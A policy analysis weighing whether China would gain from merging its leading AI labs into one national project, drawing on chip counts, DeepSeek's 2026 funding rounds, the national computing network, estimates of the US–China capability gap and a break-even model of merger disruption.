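In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei published PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters, which they trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. They did this four years before DeepSeek tried and failed to train a large model on Huawei's hardware. But the original 910 came from a Taiwanese factory that American restrictions later stopped Huawei from using. Few labs followed this example, and RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by June 2025.

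Zhu Songchun returned from the United States to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The institute has pursued a different kind of AI, one that learns from small amounts of data and has its own values and understanding of the physical world. Its best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual child presented in 2024. BIGAI hasn't produced a rival to R1 or Kimi K3, but that was never its main aim. If large language models turn out to have a basic limitation, China may benefit from BIGAI's work on an alternative.

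Private labs have clearly done better than state-backed institutes at building frontier models and at finding methods that rivals adopt, but that doesn't prove state ownership caused the difference. The institutes have broader duties and probably had less computing power than companies such as ByteDance, and good researchers could earn more by leaving. MERICS also credits academic and state-backed labs with producing start-ups and much of China's top AI talent, a contribution that comparing only their models would miss.

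This record offers only limited support for a merger, because Wu Dao's researchers could take what they had learned to new companies that competed with one another. If a merged lab stopped its staff from leaving to start rivals, it would lose one of the main ways earlier public research produced benefits.

### What the state adds

State direction also has benefits, and RAND expects them to outweigh the waste. In 2025 it judged that industrial policy would probably speed up Chinese AI by supporting research, talent, computing and applications, and it cited an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. MERICS adds that China has plenty of energy and subsidises its price, which helps labs that have to use less efficient chips. Private investors might also have been reluctant to support BIGAI for years without a commercial product.

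But most of this support is already available. Start-ups receive vouchers and public investment while competing with each other, and universities train researchers for all of them. The benefits of a merger should include only support that the state would refuse to give separate labs, such as a guaranteed electricity supply for one enormous data centre.

Beijing could also exempt a merged lab from its usual rules. With support from the country's top leaders, the lab might get permission to import Nvidia chips that other companies can't buy. It could release models without waiting in the normal queue, and its director might have enough authority to overrule local officials. These privileges would remove some of the delays described above, and a single trusted lab would be easier to exempt than nine competing ones.

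A permanent exemption from using Chinese chips seems less likely. If Beijing created the lab partly to make China self-reliant, letting it depend on Nvidia would defeat part of the purpose. An exemption could also end if a senior supporter lost influence. Researchers planning next year's training run would need some confidence that the rules wouldn't change halfway through.

Private companies have bureaucracies too. Alibaba's plan to divide the Qwen team led its technical head to resign, and White heard about rival teams at one company that wouldn't share their results. Internal disagreements also seem to have contributed to DeepSeek's problems in 2025. We should therefore compare a state-run lab with real companies, including their internal politics, and a competent state manager could do better than some of them.

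### Which costs come from consolidation itself

Some of these problems would follow almost any merger, and others depend on how well the government managed it.

| Problem | Does consolidation cause it? | What good administration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go to favoured cities or companies | No, and a merger could reduce it | Allocate chips by research need |
| Researchers must use Chinese chips | No, but one bad decision would affect every team | Change chips gradually and keep an alternative |
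| Experiments need approval | Partly, because a larger lab needs more rules | Give each team chips to use freely |
| Releases need approval | No | Set deadlines for decisions |
| The lab must serve political goals | Partly, because ministries would have only one frontier lab to use | Protect a budget for research |
| Researchers lose outside information | Partly, because a national lab is likely to be more secret | Keep publishing methods |
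| People fear punishment for failure | No, but they would have fewer other employers | Judge managers by what they learn as well as what they achieve |

Better administration can't fully replace independent labs. When DeepSeek's run failed, Chinese officials could see that companies using Nvidia chips were still making progress. If the labs were merged and used only Ascend chips, officials would find it harder to tell whether the hardware, the researchers or the basic idea had caused a failure. They could still compare the merged lab with American labs, but those labs publish less and have far more computing power.

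A careful government could keep some of this information by having teams in the merged lab use different hardware. The lab could try post-training on Ascend first, then train a small model there from scratch, and keep the main model on Nvidia until both had worked. DeepSeek ended up with a similar division after its failure, using each company's chips for what they did best. A merged lab could start with that arrangement if officials accepted its engineers' judgement about when the Chinese chips were ready.

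## Coordination without a merger

China might get some of the benefits of a merger while its labs stay rivals. The labs could share chips, investors could put more money into the strongest company, or weaker companies could fail and sell their assets to stronger ones. All three are already happening, though mostly on too small a scale to replace a merger.

### The national computing network

Since 2022 the Chinese government has been building a national computing network under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It planned eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Companies in coastal cities are supposed to send work to provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities up to 2030, continues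 the project.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the network should pool computing power and send work to data centres with spare capacity. For each job, a scheduling platform looks for a site that has enough idle chips and can run the customer's software, and the data is sent there for processing. This works for small jobs that can wait, but few sites would have thousands of matching chips idle for the weeks that a frontier training run takes.

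American Affairs projects that Guizhou province, for example, will have 190 exaflops of computing power in 2026, spread across more than 50 data centres. It compares this to about 47,000 H100s, using the fastest speed Nvidia quotes for the chip, which few jobs reach. At the H100's ordinary speed for 8-bit numbers, the total would be about 96,000. The average data centre would therefore have only one or two thousand H100-equivalents. Many of the data centres also belong to companies such as Tencent and Huawei, which have their own uses for them.

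It isn't clear how busy the network is. Schaefer cites an estimate from a state-backed think tank that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. She uses it to show how many Chinese organisations still run their own computers instead of renting from a cloud company, not to measure how much of the time chips are working. Demand for data centres in Gui'an, a development zone in Guizhou, was more than six times higher in early 2025 than a year earlier, but that figure doesn't separate AI training from other work. There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has trained its main model through the network.

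If half of Guizhou's capacity, by the lower figure, were idle and ByteDance got all the idle chips, they would add about 7% to the 330,000 H100-equivalents estimated earlier for the company. At the growth rates used earlier, the extra chips would be worth about nine days. If all eight hubs had as much to spare, the gain would be about two months. Even this is optimistic, because other customers would want the spare chips too.

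A very large shared cluster could do more. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same DigiChina collection that the plan includes "exploring" such clusters, along with government purchases of computing services and cheaper compute for smaller firms. But the benefit of sharing a cluster would be limited. Suppose five equal labs each use 15% of their research compute for final training runs, and they put those chips into one cluster and take turns. Each lab would have five times as many chips for a fifth of the time, so its run would finish sooner but the model would get no more computation than before. To train a model with five times the computation, one lab would have to use the other four labs' turns too.

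The labs could compete for the cluster. Each would test its ideas on its own chips, and the lab with the best results would use the cluster for that year's big run. China could then have a training run about as large as a merged lab's and still have five independent groups looking for better methods. The larger run would gain China roughly the three to five months estimated for a merger's extra chips.

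But ByteDance might then be paying to improve a competitor's model. It would presumably want the finished weights in return, and someone would have to judge the contest. That arrangement would be close to a joint programme. A shared pool can't easily provide most of the computing benefit of a merger while leaving the labs fully independent.

The network would start to resemble a merger if officials used it to choose between research plans, or if they made companies contribute their private chips. The five-year plan seems to move away from that kind of control. Ben Murphy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in the DigiChina collection that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, partners and spending when they work on state-funded projects.

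### State and private money in DeepSeek

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's semiconductor investment fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round of outside funding, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek nears US$45 billion valuation as China's "Big Fund" leads investment talks*. People close to the negotiations gave the Shanghai Securities News a similar account, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal chinês negocia liderar primeira rodada de investimento na DeepSeek* (2026). Some later articles described the investment as complete, but it probably never happened in that form.

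金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) doesn't list the chip fund among DeepSeek's first-round investors. The state money came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put in about 980 million yuan. The published lists for the second round don't name the chip fund either, but it is indirectly connected to DeepSeek because it helped finance the chipmaker SMIC, which invested in that round.

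That round was about twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that it included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet, relayed The Information's figures, which show a big increase in state money.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
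| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the national AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Founder's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.4% |

Company records confirm that Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom took part in DeepSeek's second funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The records don't include the total raised, so that figure still depends on unnamed sources. The figures for the founder's stakes come from company filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

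Investors in DeepSeek's first funding round got very little control. They had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and got both votes and the right to sell. This account comes from The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information and notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify it.

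DeepSeek's second funding round kept investment separate from voting rights, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Investors received limited information and had almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because they wouldn't accept the structure.

ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that companies dealing with DeepSeek are now effectively dealing with both Liang and Beijing. If the fund does have votes, Tech Buzz China's report that Liang kept all of them was slightly wrong. But 1 billion yuan at the first round's valuation of nearly 400 billion would buy only about a quarter of 1% of the company. The fund may learn more about DeepSeek than other investors do, but it can't outvote anyone who matters.

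Liang's stake fell in the second round by almost exactly as much as the new shares would have diluted it if he had sold none of his own. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, so his 67.4% is just enough to approve one alone, and he can block any he opposes. He also controls the management of the second-round investors' partnership, which holds another 17.3%. Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment gave it a share of that partnership equivalent to less than 2% of DeepSeek, which leaves Tencent no obvious way to combine DeepSeek's research with its own.

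### What DeepSeek's money can buy

The second round raised at least 30 times DeepSeek's previous reported annual spending. At the prices used earlier for ByteDance, the whole sum would buy about 430,000 H100-equivalents. A quarter of that would be more than DeepSeek probably had in 2024. DeepSeek could therefore double its computing power without a merger, which is about as much as a merger might add for the best-equipped Chinese lab.

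DeepSeek won't be able to spend all the money that way. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because high-end Nvidia chips had become more expensive, and partly to protect itself if the AI boom collapsed. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* points out that DeepSeek can't buy the best American chips, so it has less reason to match its American rivals' budgets. Those budgets are far larger; Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

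More funding for DeepSeek adds few chips to China's total while export controls and Chinese factories' capacity limit the supply. A chip that DeepSeek buys is often one that a rival can't. The funding concentrates computing power, as a merger would, but Alibaba and ByteDance can still outbid DeepSeek or use their chips for different research.

Some of DeepSeek's new investors could help it get scarce hardware. etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) says that DeepSeek's shareholders now cover almost the whole computing industry, from electricity generation to finished devices. They include SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Both might favour DeepSeek when supplies are short, though there are no reports of such a deal.

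### Limits on American investment

Chinese AI companies have fewer alternatives to domestic money than they once did. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. The United States had already restricted such investment through an order that took effect in January 2025. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the order prohibits some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others. Peng cites a South China Morning Post report that the United States issued its first fine for such an investment in October 2026, over a robotics AI deal.

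The Chinese rule probably hasn't cost the labs much money so far, because most foreign investors had already left. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. State-owned investors provided 82% of new money for venture funds in 2024.

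That dependence gives the government influence even where it has no votes. A lab that disappoints officials may find it hard to replace state money with American money, and it needs regulators' permission to list its shares in Shanghai. In September, 金融界 reported that Citic Securities had begun examining DeepSeek's business for a listing, but the two hadn't signed a formal agreement to prepare for one. By late November, DeepSeek was still aiming to list in 2027.

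So far, Liang seems to have kept control of the research. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still committed to pursuing AGI, although few of them would have chosen that as a business plan. The arrangement would look more like a merger if state investors gained a veto over his research, or if the same officials joined the boards of several labs. An order to share unreleased models or chips with a rival would be a clearer sign, even without a change in ownership.

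### Failures, takeovers and newcomers

The market might also concentrate the industry without any official plan. Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or gave up their registration in two years. Very few of them can have developed large models, since Qian found only about 6,000 filings in the national registers. Most were companies that used AI or claimed to use it.

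Wang sees these failures as a likely result of industrial policy. The government funds more companies than the market can support, as it did with solar panels and electric cars, and some of these sectors become strong industries. Much of the money goes through funds run by local governments or private investors, who choose the recipients. The policy may eventually leave fewer developers, but in the meantime it helps new ones enter.

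DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash pushed down the share prices of two listed start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, in September. Investors now speak of a "DeepSeek death zone", where a company can beat neither DeepSeek's performance nor its prices. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported in November that Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 85% from their peak in June and that MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price. Zhipu's shares had risen 2,000% to reach that peak, so a fall of 85% would still leave them at about three times their starting price.

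New share sales are also becoming harder. In November the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed people, that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings. A long pause would hurt start-ups that need to raise money soon. Moonshot has more time because it has closed a private round at a valuation of about $50 billion. It still plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

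No closure or merger among the nine leading developers was known as of early December 2026. A takeover would add fairly little computing power. If ByteDance bought both Zhipu and MiniMax, it would gain less than 120,000 H100-equivalents, equal to at most about six weeks of progress at the same growth rates. It might gain more from the two labs' researchers, if they stayed. China would still have several lines of research after one or two takeovers, because the remaining labs would be independent.

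Newcomers are also replacing some of the competition that might be lost if other labs fail. The three that Osawa describes appear to be the game company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. They can pay for AI research from their other businesses, so low model prices needn't force them out. Meituan has also invested in DeepSeek, which suggests that it sees a stake in the leading start-up as a supplement to its own model rather than a replacement.

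Companies can return to the market after a takeover. Peng relays reports that Manus, which makes AI agents, raised more than $500 million in October after separating from Meta and is reopening its Beijing office. A move towards consolidation would instead involve one company buying several rivals, or officials pressing investors to sell to the same buyer.

### Three interpretations of Chinese policy

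Whether these arrangements could lead to a merger depends partly on how the Chinese government usually works. Some writers emphasise central direction, with Beijing deciding what the country needs and assigning each region or company a part. The computing network is the best evidence for this, since the central government chose the hubs and planned how work would move between them. But American Affairs treats the network as an exception to Beijing's habit of encouraging provinces to compete. Guizhou and other inland provinces also found their roles without instructions from Beijing, largely because they had cheap power and land.

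American Affairs gives provincial competition at least as much weight. Local officials win promotion by showing results in favoured industries, so they copy each other's policies and try to offer companies better terms. Shanghai will pay up to 80% of a company's training fees. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of Chinese computing power but only 30% for foreign. The national AI fund adds to this competition by requiring provinces to contribute their own money.

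Xi Jinping complained about the result in July 2025, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Schaefer reports that the new five-year plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go. That could reduce wasteful construction without reducing the number of labs. Local governments would object much more to merging the labs, since Hangzhou has DeepSeek and Alibaba to protect, and Beijing has Moonshot and Zhipu.

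Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism" for a system in which the state plans the electricity, data centres, chips and training of researchers, then lets companies compete. Charles Sun of Yale similarly argues in the DigiChina collection that the government influences companies through incentives rather than telling them which models to build or chips to use. The finance ministry, for example, has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips partly to win public contracts. Sun's account slightly understates direct pressure, since officials reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei's chips in 2025, but it does explain why the labs can make such different choices.

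Managed pluralism best describes how the state treats the labs, while central orchestration fits the data centres and provincial competition explains much of the local funding. DeepSeek's second funding round is especially hard to explain as central control. State investors provided more than a quarter of the money on terms that Liang set, and those who disliked the terms stayed out instead of forcing him to change them.

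But the government could change its approach. According to American Affairs, Beijing hasn't yet settled on a single strategy for AI, so some of today's variety may come from indecision. The government already has a national computing network, state shareholders in a leading lab and the power to block American investment. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI was close, they could use these to bring the labs under closer control much faster than they could without them.

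## What consolidation would do to the US–China gap

The AI Futures Project expected consolidation to keep China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The Chinese labs haven't merged, but most estimates from 2026 already put them only four to eight months behind.

### How large the gap is now

Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with its Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated the gap by testing DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made its own estimate by testing how well models can hack computer systems, and Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. Ahmed (2026) gives a newer Epoch AI figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

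| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, on many benchmarks | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed in November 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American frontier | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the American frontier, on many benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models, on hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
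| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months |

The last row measures the lag of open-weight models, not of Chinese models. It leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max and would include an open American one. It therefore overstates China's lag if the best Chinese model is closed, and understates it if the best open model is American.

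Even for the same models, the estimated lag in months depends on the method. Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

The gap is hard to measure partly because labs release models in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* UK AISI placed V4-Pro, released in April 2026, between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. V4-Pro was therefore about five months behind if matched with Opus 4.5 and eight if matched with GPT-5. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 145, with a range of about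 143–147, which covers more than three months of progress.

The gap also varies by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking. It still did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

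Leaderboard percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index says it "has effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at around 3% in October. These figures don't show how long the last few per cent would take to close. An easy test also can't separate strong models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most built one that worked perfectly. By contrast, Ahmed reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

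Most of these comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates China's lag, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the gap to account for this, based on a personal estimate. A reasonable figure for late 2026 is therefore six to eight months between released models, and perhaps eight to ten between the best models inside the labs.

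### What compute alone would predict

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the American leader has one and a half to two times as much compute as the merged Chinese lab. If compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (a = 3), the months formula converts this to a lead of two to three months. The group forecasts a lead of three to six months, which allows for some effect from China's other disadvantages.

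The American advantage over any separate Chinese lab is much larger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about five times as many H100-equivalents as ByteDance could have bought that year. The ratio may be closer to ten after allowing for ByteDance's weaker chips and its other products. Having five to ten times as much compute corresponds to a lead of seven to ten months, which is close to the measured gap.

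But that agreement is partly luck, because the best Chinese models have mostly come from companies with fewer chips than ByteDance. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. IFP thinks this should put the American labs 13 months ahead, and the months formula gives 12. The actual gap is smaller, so something besides chips must be narrowing it.

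IFP attributes about six and a half months of this to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks following the leader also helps in other ways, and calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind someone else to save energy. For example, a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and already knows which research directions have worked. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind without drafting.

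Chinese labs may also get more from each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who argues there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover better methods faster. Chinese methods such as multi-head latent attention (MLA) are improvements, but American labs can read about them too. Compute ratios also don't show how much of a company's compute goes into its best model.

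*AI 2027* made a good forecast that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026, before consolidation could have done much. If China can stay this close without a merger, a merger might seem enough to bring it almost level. The extra chips are worth three to five months, which would cut a seven-month gap to two to four months.

This is a best case, because copying becomes less useful as the gap closes. A Chinese lab can't train on the answers of an American model that doesn't exist yet, or learn from a method that nobody has tried. If copying explains most of China's progress, extra chips would help less than the subtraction suggests. The best case also assumes that the merged lab would lose no time while it reorganised.

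### When the costs outweigh the chips

A simple model shows how much disruption a merger could cause before it stopped being worthwhile. It compares the merged lab with the best separate lab that China would otherwise have:

Net change in log effective compute = ln k − ln a × [d + s(T − d)]

k is the factor by which the merger multiplies the lab's compute, and T is the number of years since the merger. Research on better methods stops for the first d years, then runs slower by a fraction s than it would have without the merger. The terms in square brackets add up to the years of research lost to the merger. The merged lab is ahead of where the separate lab would have been as long as the result is positive.

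Suppose a merger triples the lab's compute, but research stops for six months and then runs 25% slower. If efficiency grows threefold a year, tripling compute equals one year of research. The pause offsets half of that year, and the slowdown offsets another quarter of a year in each year that follows, so the advantage is gone two and a half years after the merger. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, each lost month sets the lab back further, and the advantage is gone after 11 months.

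| Compute multiplier (k) | Yearly efficiency growth (a) | Research the lab can afford to lose | Break-even: 6-month halt, then 25% slower | Break-even: 3-month halt, then 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 months | 2.5 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 | 6 | 7 months | 11 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 3 | 8 months | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 6 | 5 months | Never recovers the halt | 1.6 years |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 months | Never recovers the halt | 1.4 years |
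| 1.5 | 6 | 3 months | Never recovers the halt | Never recovers the halt |

A merger might bring a multiplier of 1.5 if it also made ByteDance lose its rented chips. The extra chips would then be worth only about four months of research, even with a = 3, so a six-month halt would outweigh the benefit.

The halts and slowdowns are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much merging AI labs would set back research. The 25% slowdown is about halfway between the 11% fall in patents among inventors who stayed after drug-company acquisitions and the fall of more than 40% at merged drug companies. A six-month halt is severe, but a year at half speed would lose just as much research. Google's merger of its AI groups seems to have gone better than either, though the groups already had the same owner.

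The sign of s is also uncertain. A merged lab could run more experiments, and research would speed up if these helped more than the disruption hurt. If research ran 20% faster after the six-month halt, with triple the chips and a = 3, the merged lab would be more than two months ahead when the halt ended and would gain about another month every year after that. A positive s is more plausible if progress depends on tests close to full scale, since the merged lab might not be able to run more of those.

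The model also assumes that chips keep arriving as fast as they would have without a merger. If the merged lab's compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the lab would lose about one extra month each year. If its chip supply stopped growing for six months, it would lose three and a half months, most of what it gained by tripling its compute.

### Why the date of AGI matters

Under these assumptions, a merger helps most at the beginning, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how soon after the merger AGI arrives. The next table shows the gap when AGI arrives, based on the six-month halt and the 25% slowdown. It assumes that separate labs would have stayed seven months behind.

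| Time from merger to AGI | 3 times the compute, a = 3 | 3 times, a = 6 | 2 times, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 months behind | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 1 year | 5.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 6.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| 3 years | 7.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 years | 10.0 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

The first column starts within the range the AI Futures Project predicted, but by the third year the gap is wider than it would have been without a merger. In the other columns, the benefit disappears within about a year. The early figures overstate the benefit because they ignore the time needed to train a new model. The five-year figures are probably too pessimistic, since a government that saw its lab falling behind for years might change the management or split the lab up again.

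China's overall position should be better if AGI arrives in the 2030s than if it arrives sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and that the American lead could fall to almost nothing in 2030. But a later date would also weaken the case for merging China's labs. Separate labs could use those chips too, the country would have less need to ration them, and the merger's drawbacks would have longer to build up.

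Chinese leaders would also have to choose a date for the merger without knowing when AGI would arrive. If they merged the labs in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2032, the merger could slow their research for years in between. Waiting for clearer signs of AGI would avoid that, but the reorganisation might then take up the months that mattered most.

### If AI speeds up research

The value of a merger could change if AI took over much of the research. Dean's best guess is that a leading company would need only 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers, while the share used for research experiments would grow from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The reasoning is plausible, because a lab with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have more ideas than it had chips to test them on. Extra chips would be more useful to that lab than they are to labs today.

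Anthropic argues that this would also make America's lead in compute harder to overcome. More compute leads to better methods, and better models then help build the next ones. The process has begun in China too. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

Time, like compute, would become more valuable. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress four times as fast in early 2027 and ten times as fast a few months later. At four times the speed, a lab three months behind would lack progress that would have taken a year at the old rate. The gap could therefore stay the same in months, or even shrink, while the American models' advantage in capability grew much larger.

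To help, a merger would have to be finished before the acceleration began. At four times the normal speed, a lab that halted for six months would lose two years of ordinary progress. With a = 3, that is a ninefold loss of efficiency, more than the gain from pooling chips, which would increase compute at most fivefold. But a lab that had merged a year earlier and recovered would start the acceleration with two or three times as many chips for its AI researchers. This advantage is less likely to decide the whole race if, as estimated earlier, each round of improvement would add less than the one before, but it still could.

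### How the United States might respond

None of these figures allows for an American reaction, and a national Chinese project would probably provoke one. The easiest response would be to tighten export controls. The AI Futures Project points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a budget of only $200 million. It cites a CNAS proposal to spend another $57 million, including $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections. Anthropic also wants to stop companies from selling China some older chipmaking machines and from servicing the ones China already has.

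Anthropic believes that measures like these, together with action against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12–24 months. It cites a study that found stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the months formula, that much extra compute is worth a lead of 10–11 months. A 12-month lead would need 15 times as much compute, and a 24-month lead would need 225 times as much. A 24-month lead therefore depends on the Chinese labs losing their other advantages too, or on AI-driven research making the American lead grow by itself.

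American labs have already started to make distillation harder. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, and American labs are working together against it through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these defences, and Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. If the defences worked and IFP's estimate is right, China would lose about six and a half months, more than it would gain from a merger's extra chips.

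The Trump administration might also ban Chinese models, which El Financiero describes as a possibility even without a merger. A ban would probably be unpopular with American companies that use them. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. But a ban would be much easier to justify if the Chinese state ran the lab that made the models, and the lab would then lose customers who help pay for its chips.

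The strongest response would be for the United States to consolidate its own labs. Its project could then have five times as much compute as a merged Chinese lab, putting it about seven months ahead, which is roughly the gap today. But the leading American lab would also be roughly tripling its compute, and it would face the same risk of halted research and resignations. Both countries could end up with slower research and the same gap.

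A Chinese merger could also make it harder for American companies to slow down for safety reasons. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". According to ChinaTalk, slowing down would set America back less than this suggests. By the months formula, an American lab that gave up half its compute would lose about three months. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them. A merged lab would depend on American models less than today's labs do, though probably only slightly less at first.

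### What secrecy would do to both sides

The AI Futures Project thinks all the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other because of leaks. A merged national lab and the American companies competing with it would probably both try to stop leaks.

China would lose more if both sides managed to keep their methods from each other. ChinaTalk acknowledges that Chinese labs have produced important innovations, particularly in efficiency, but says American innovations far outnumber them. American labs would lose free access to methods such as DeepSeek's, and this would matter because they can test those methods on many more chips than Chinese labs can. But they could still learn from each other's models and former employees, while the merged lab would have no Chinese rivals to learn from.

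If half of a Chinese lab's efficiency improvements come from outside ideas, and secrecy halves the supply of those ideas, the lab's research would run 25% slower even if the merger caused no other problems. This is the same slowdown as in the break-even model. Nobody knows what share of improvements really comes from outside ideas, but it is probably large for labs that have built on Google's mixture-of-experts models, Muon and the example of OpenAI's o1.

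Some of this is happening without a merger. Anthropic says that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open models. American companies have also limited access to some of their most capable models, and Interconnected, a technology blog, reports that many people expect these limits to end large-scale distillation. If a merged Chinese lab stopped releasing its best models, outsiders would find it much harder to measure the gap. Published measurements might show China falling behind while its unreleased models were catching up.

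### Forecasts of a narrow or a wide gap

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin estimates that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two to three while the United States was tightening its export controls. He doubts that any lead will last, because software is hard to keep secret and companies soon copy what works. He also points out that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, came from Chinese companies.

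Graylin is right that export controls haven't stopped China from catching up. But developers often choose a model because it is cheap, so OpenRouter's figures don't show that Chinese models are almost as capable as American ones. His estimate of the gap is also smaller than any measured gap. It may be more accurate for everyday tasks, and he thinks Chinese models are ahead in video generation.

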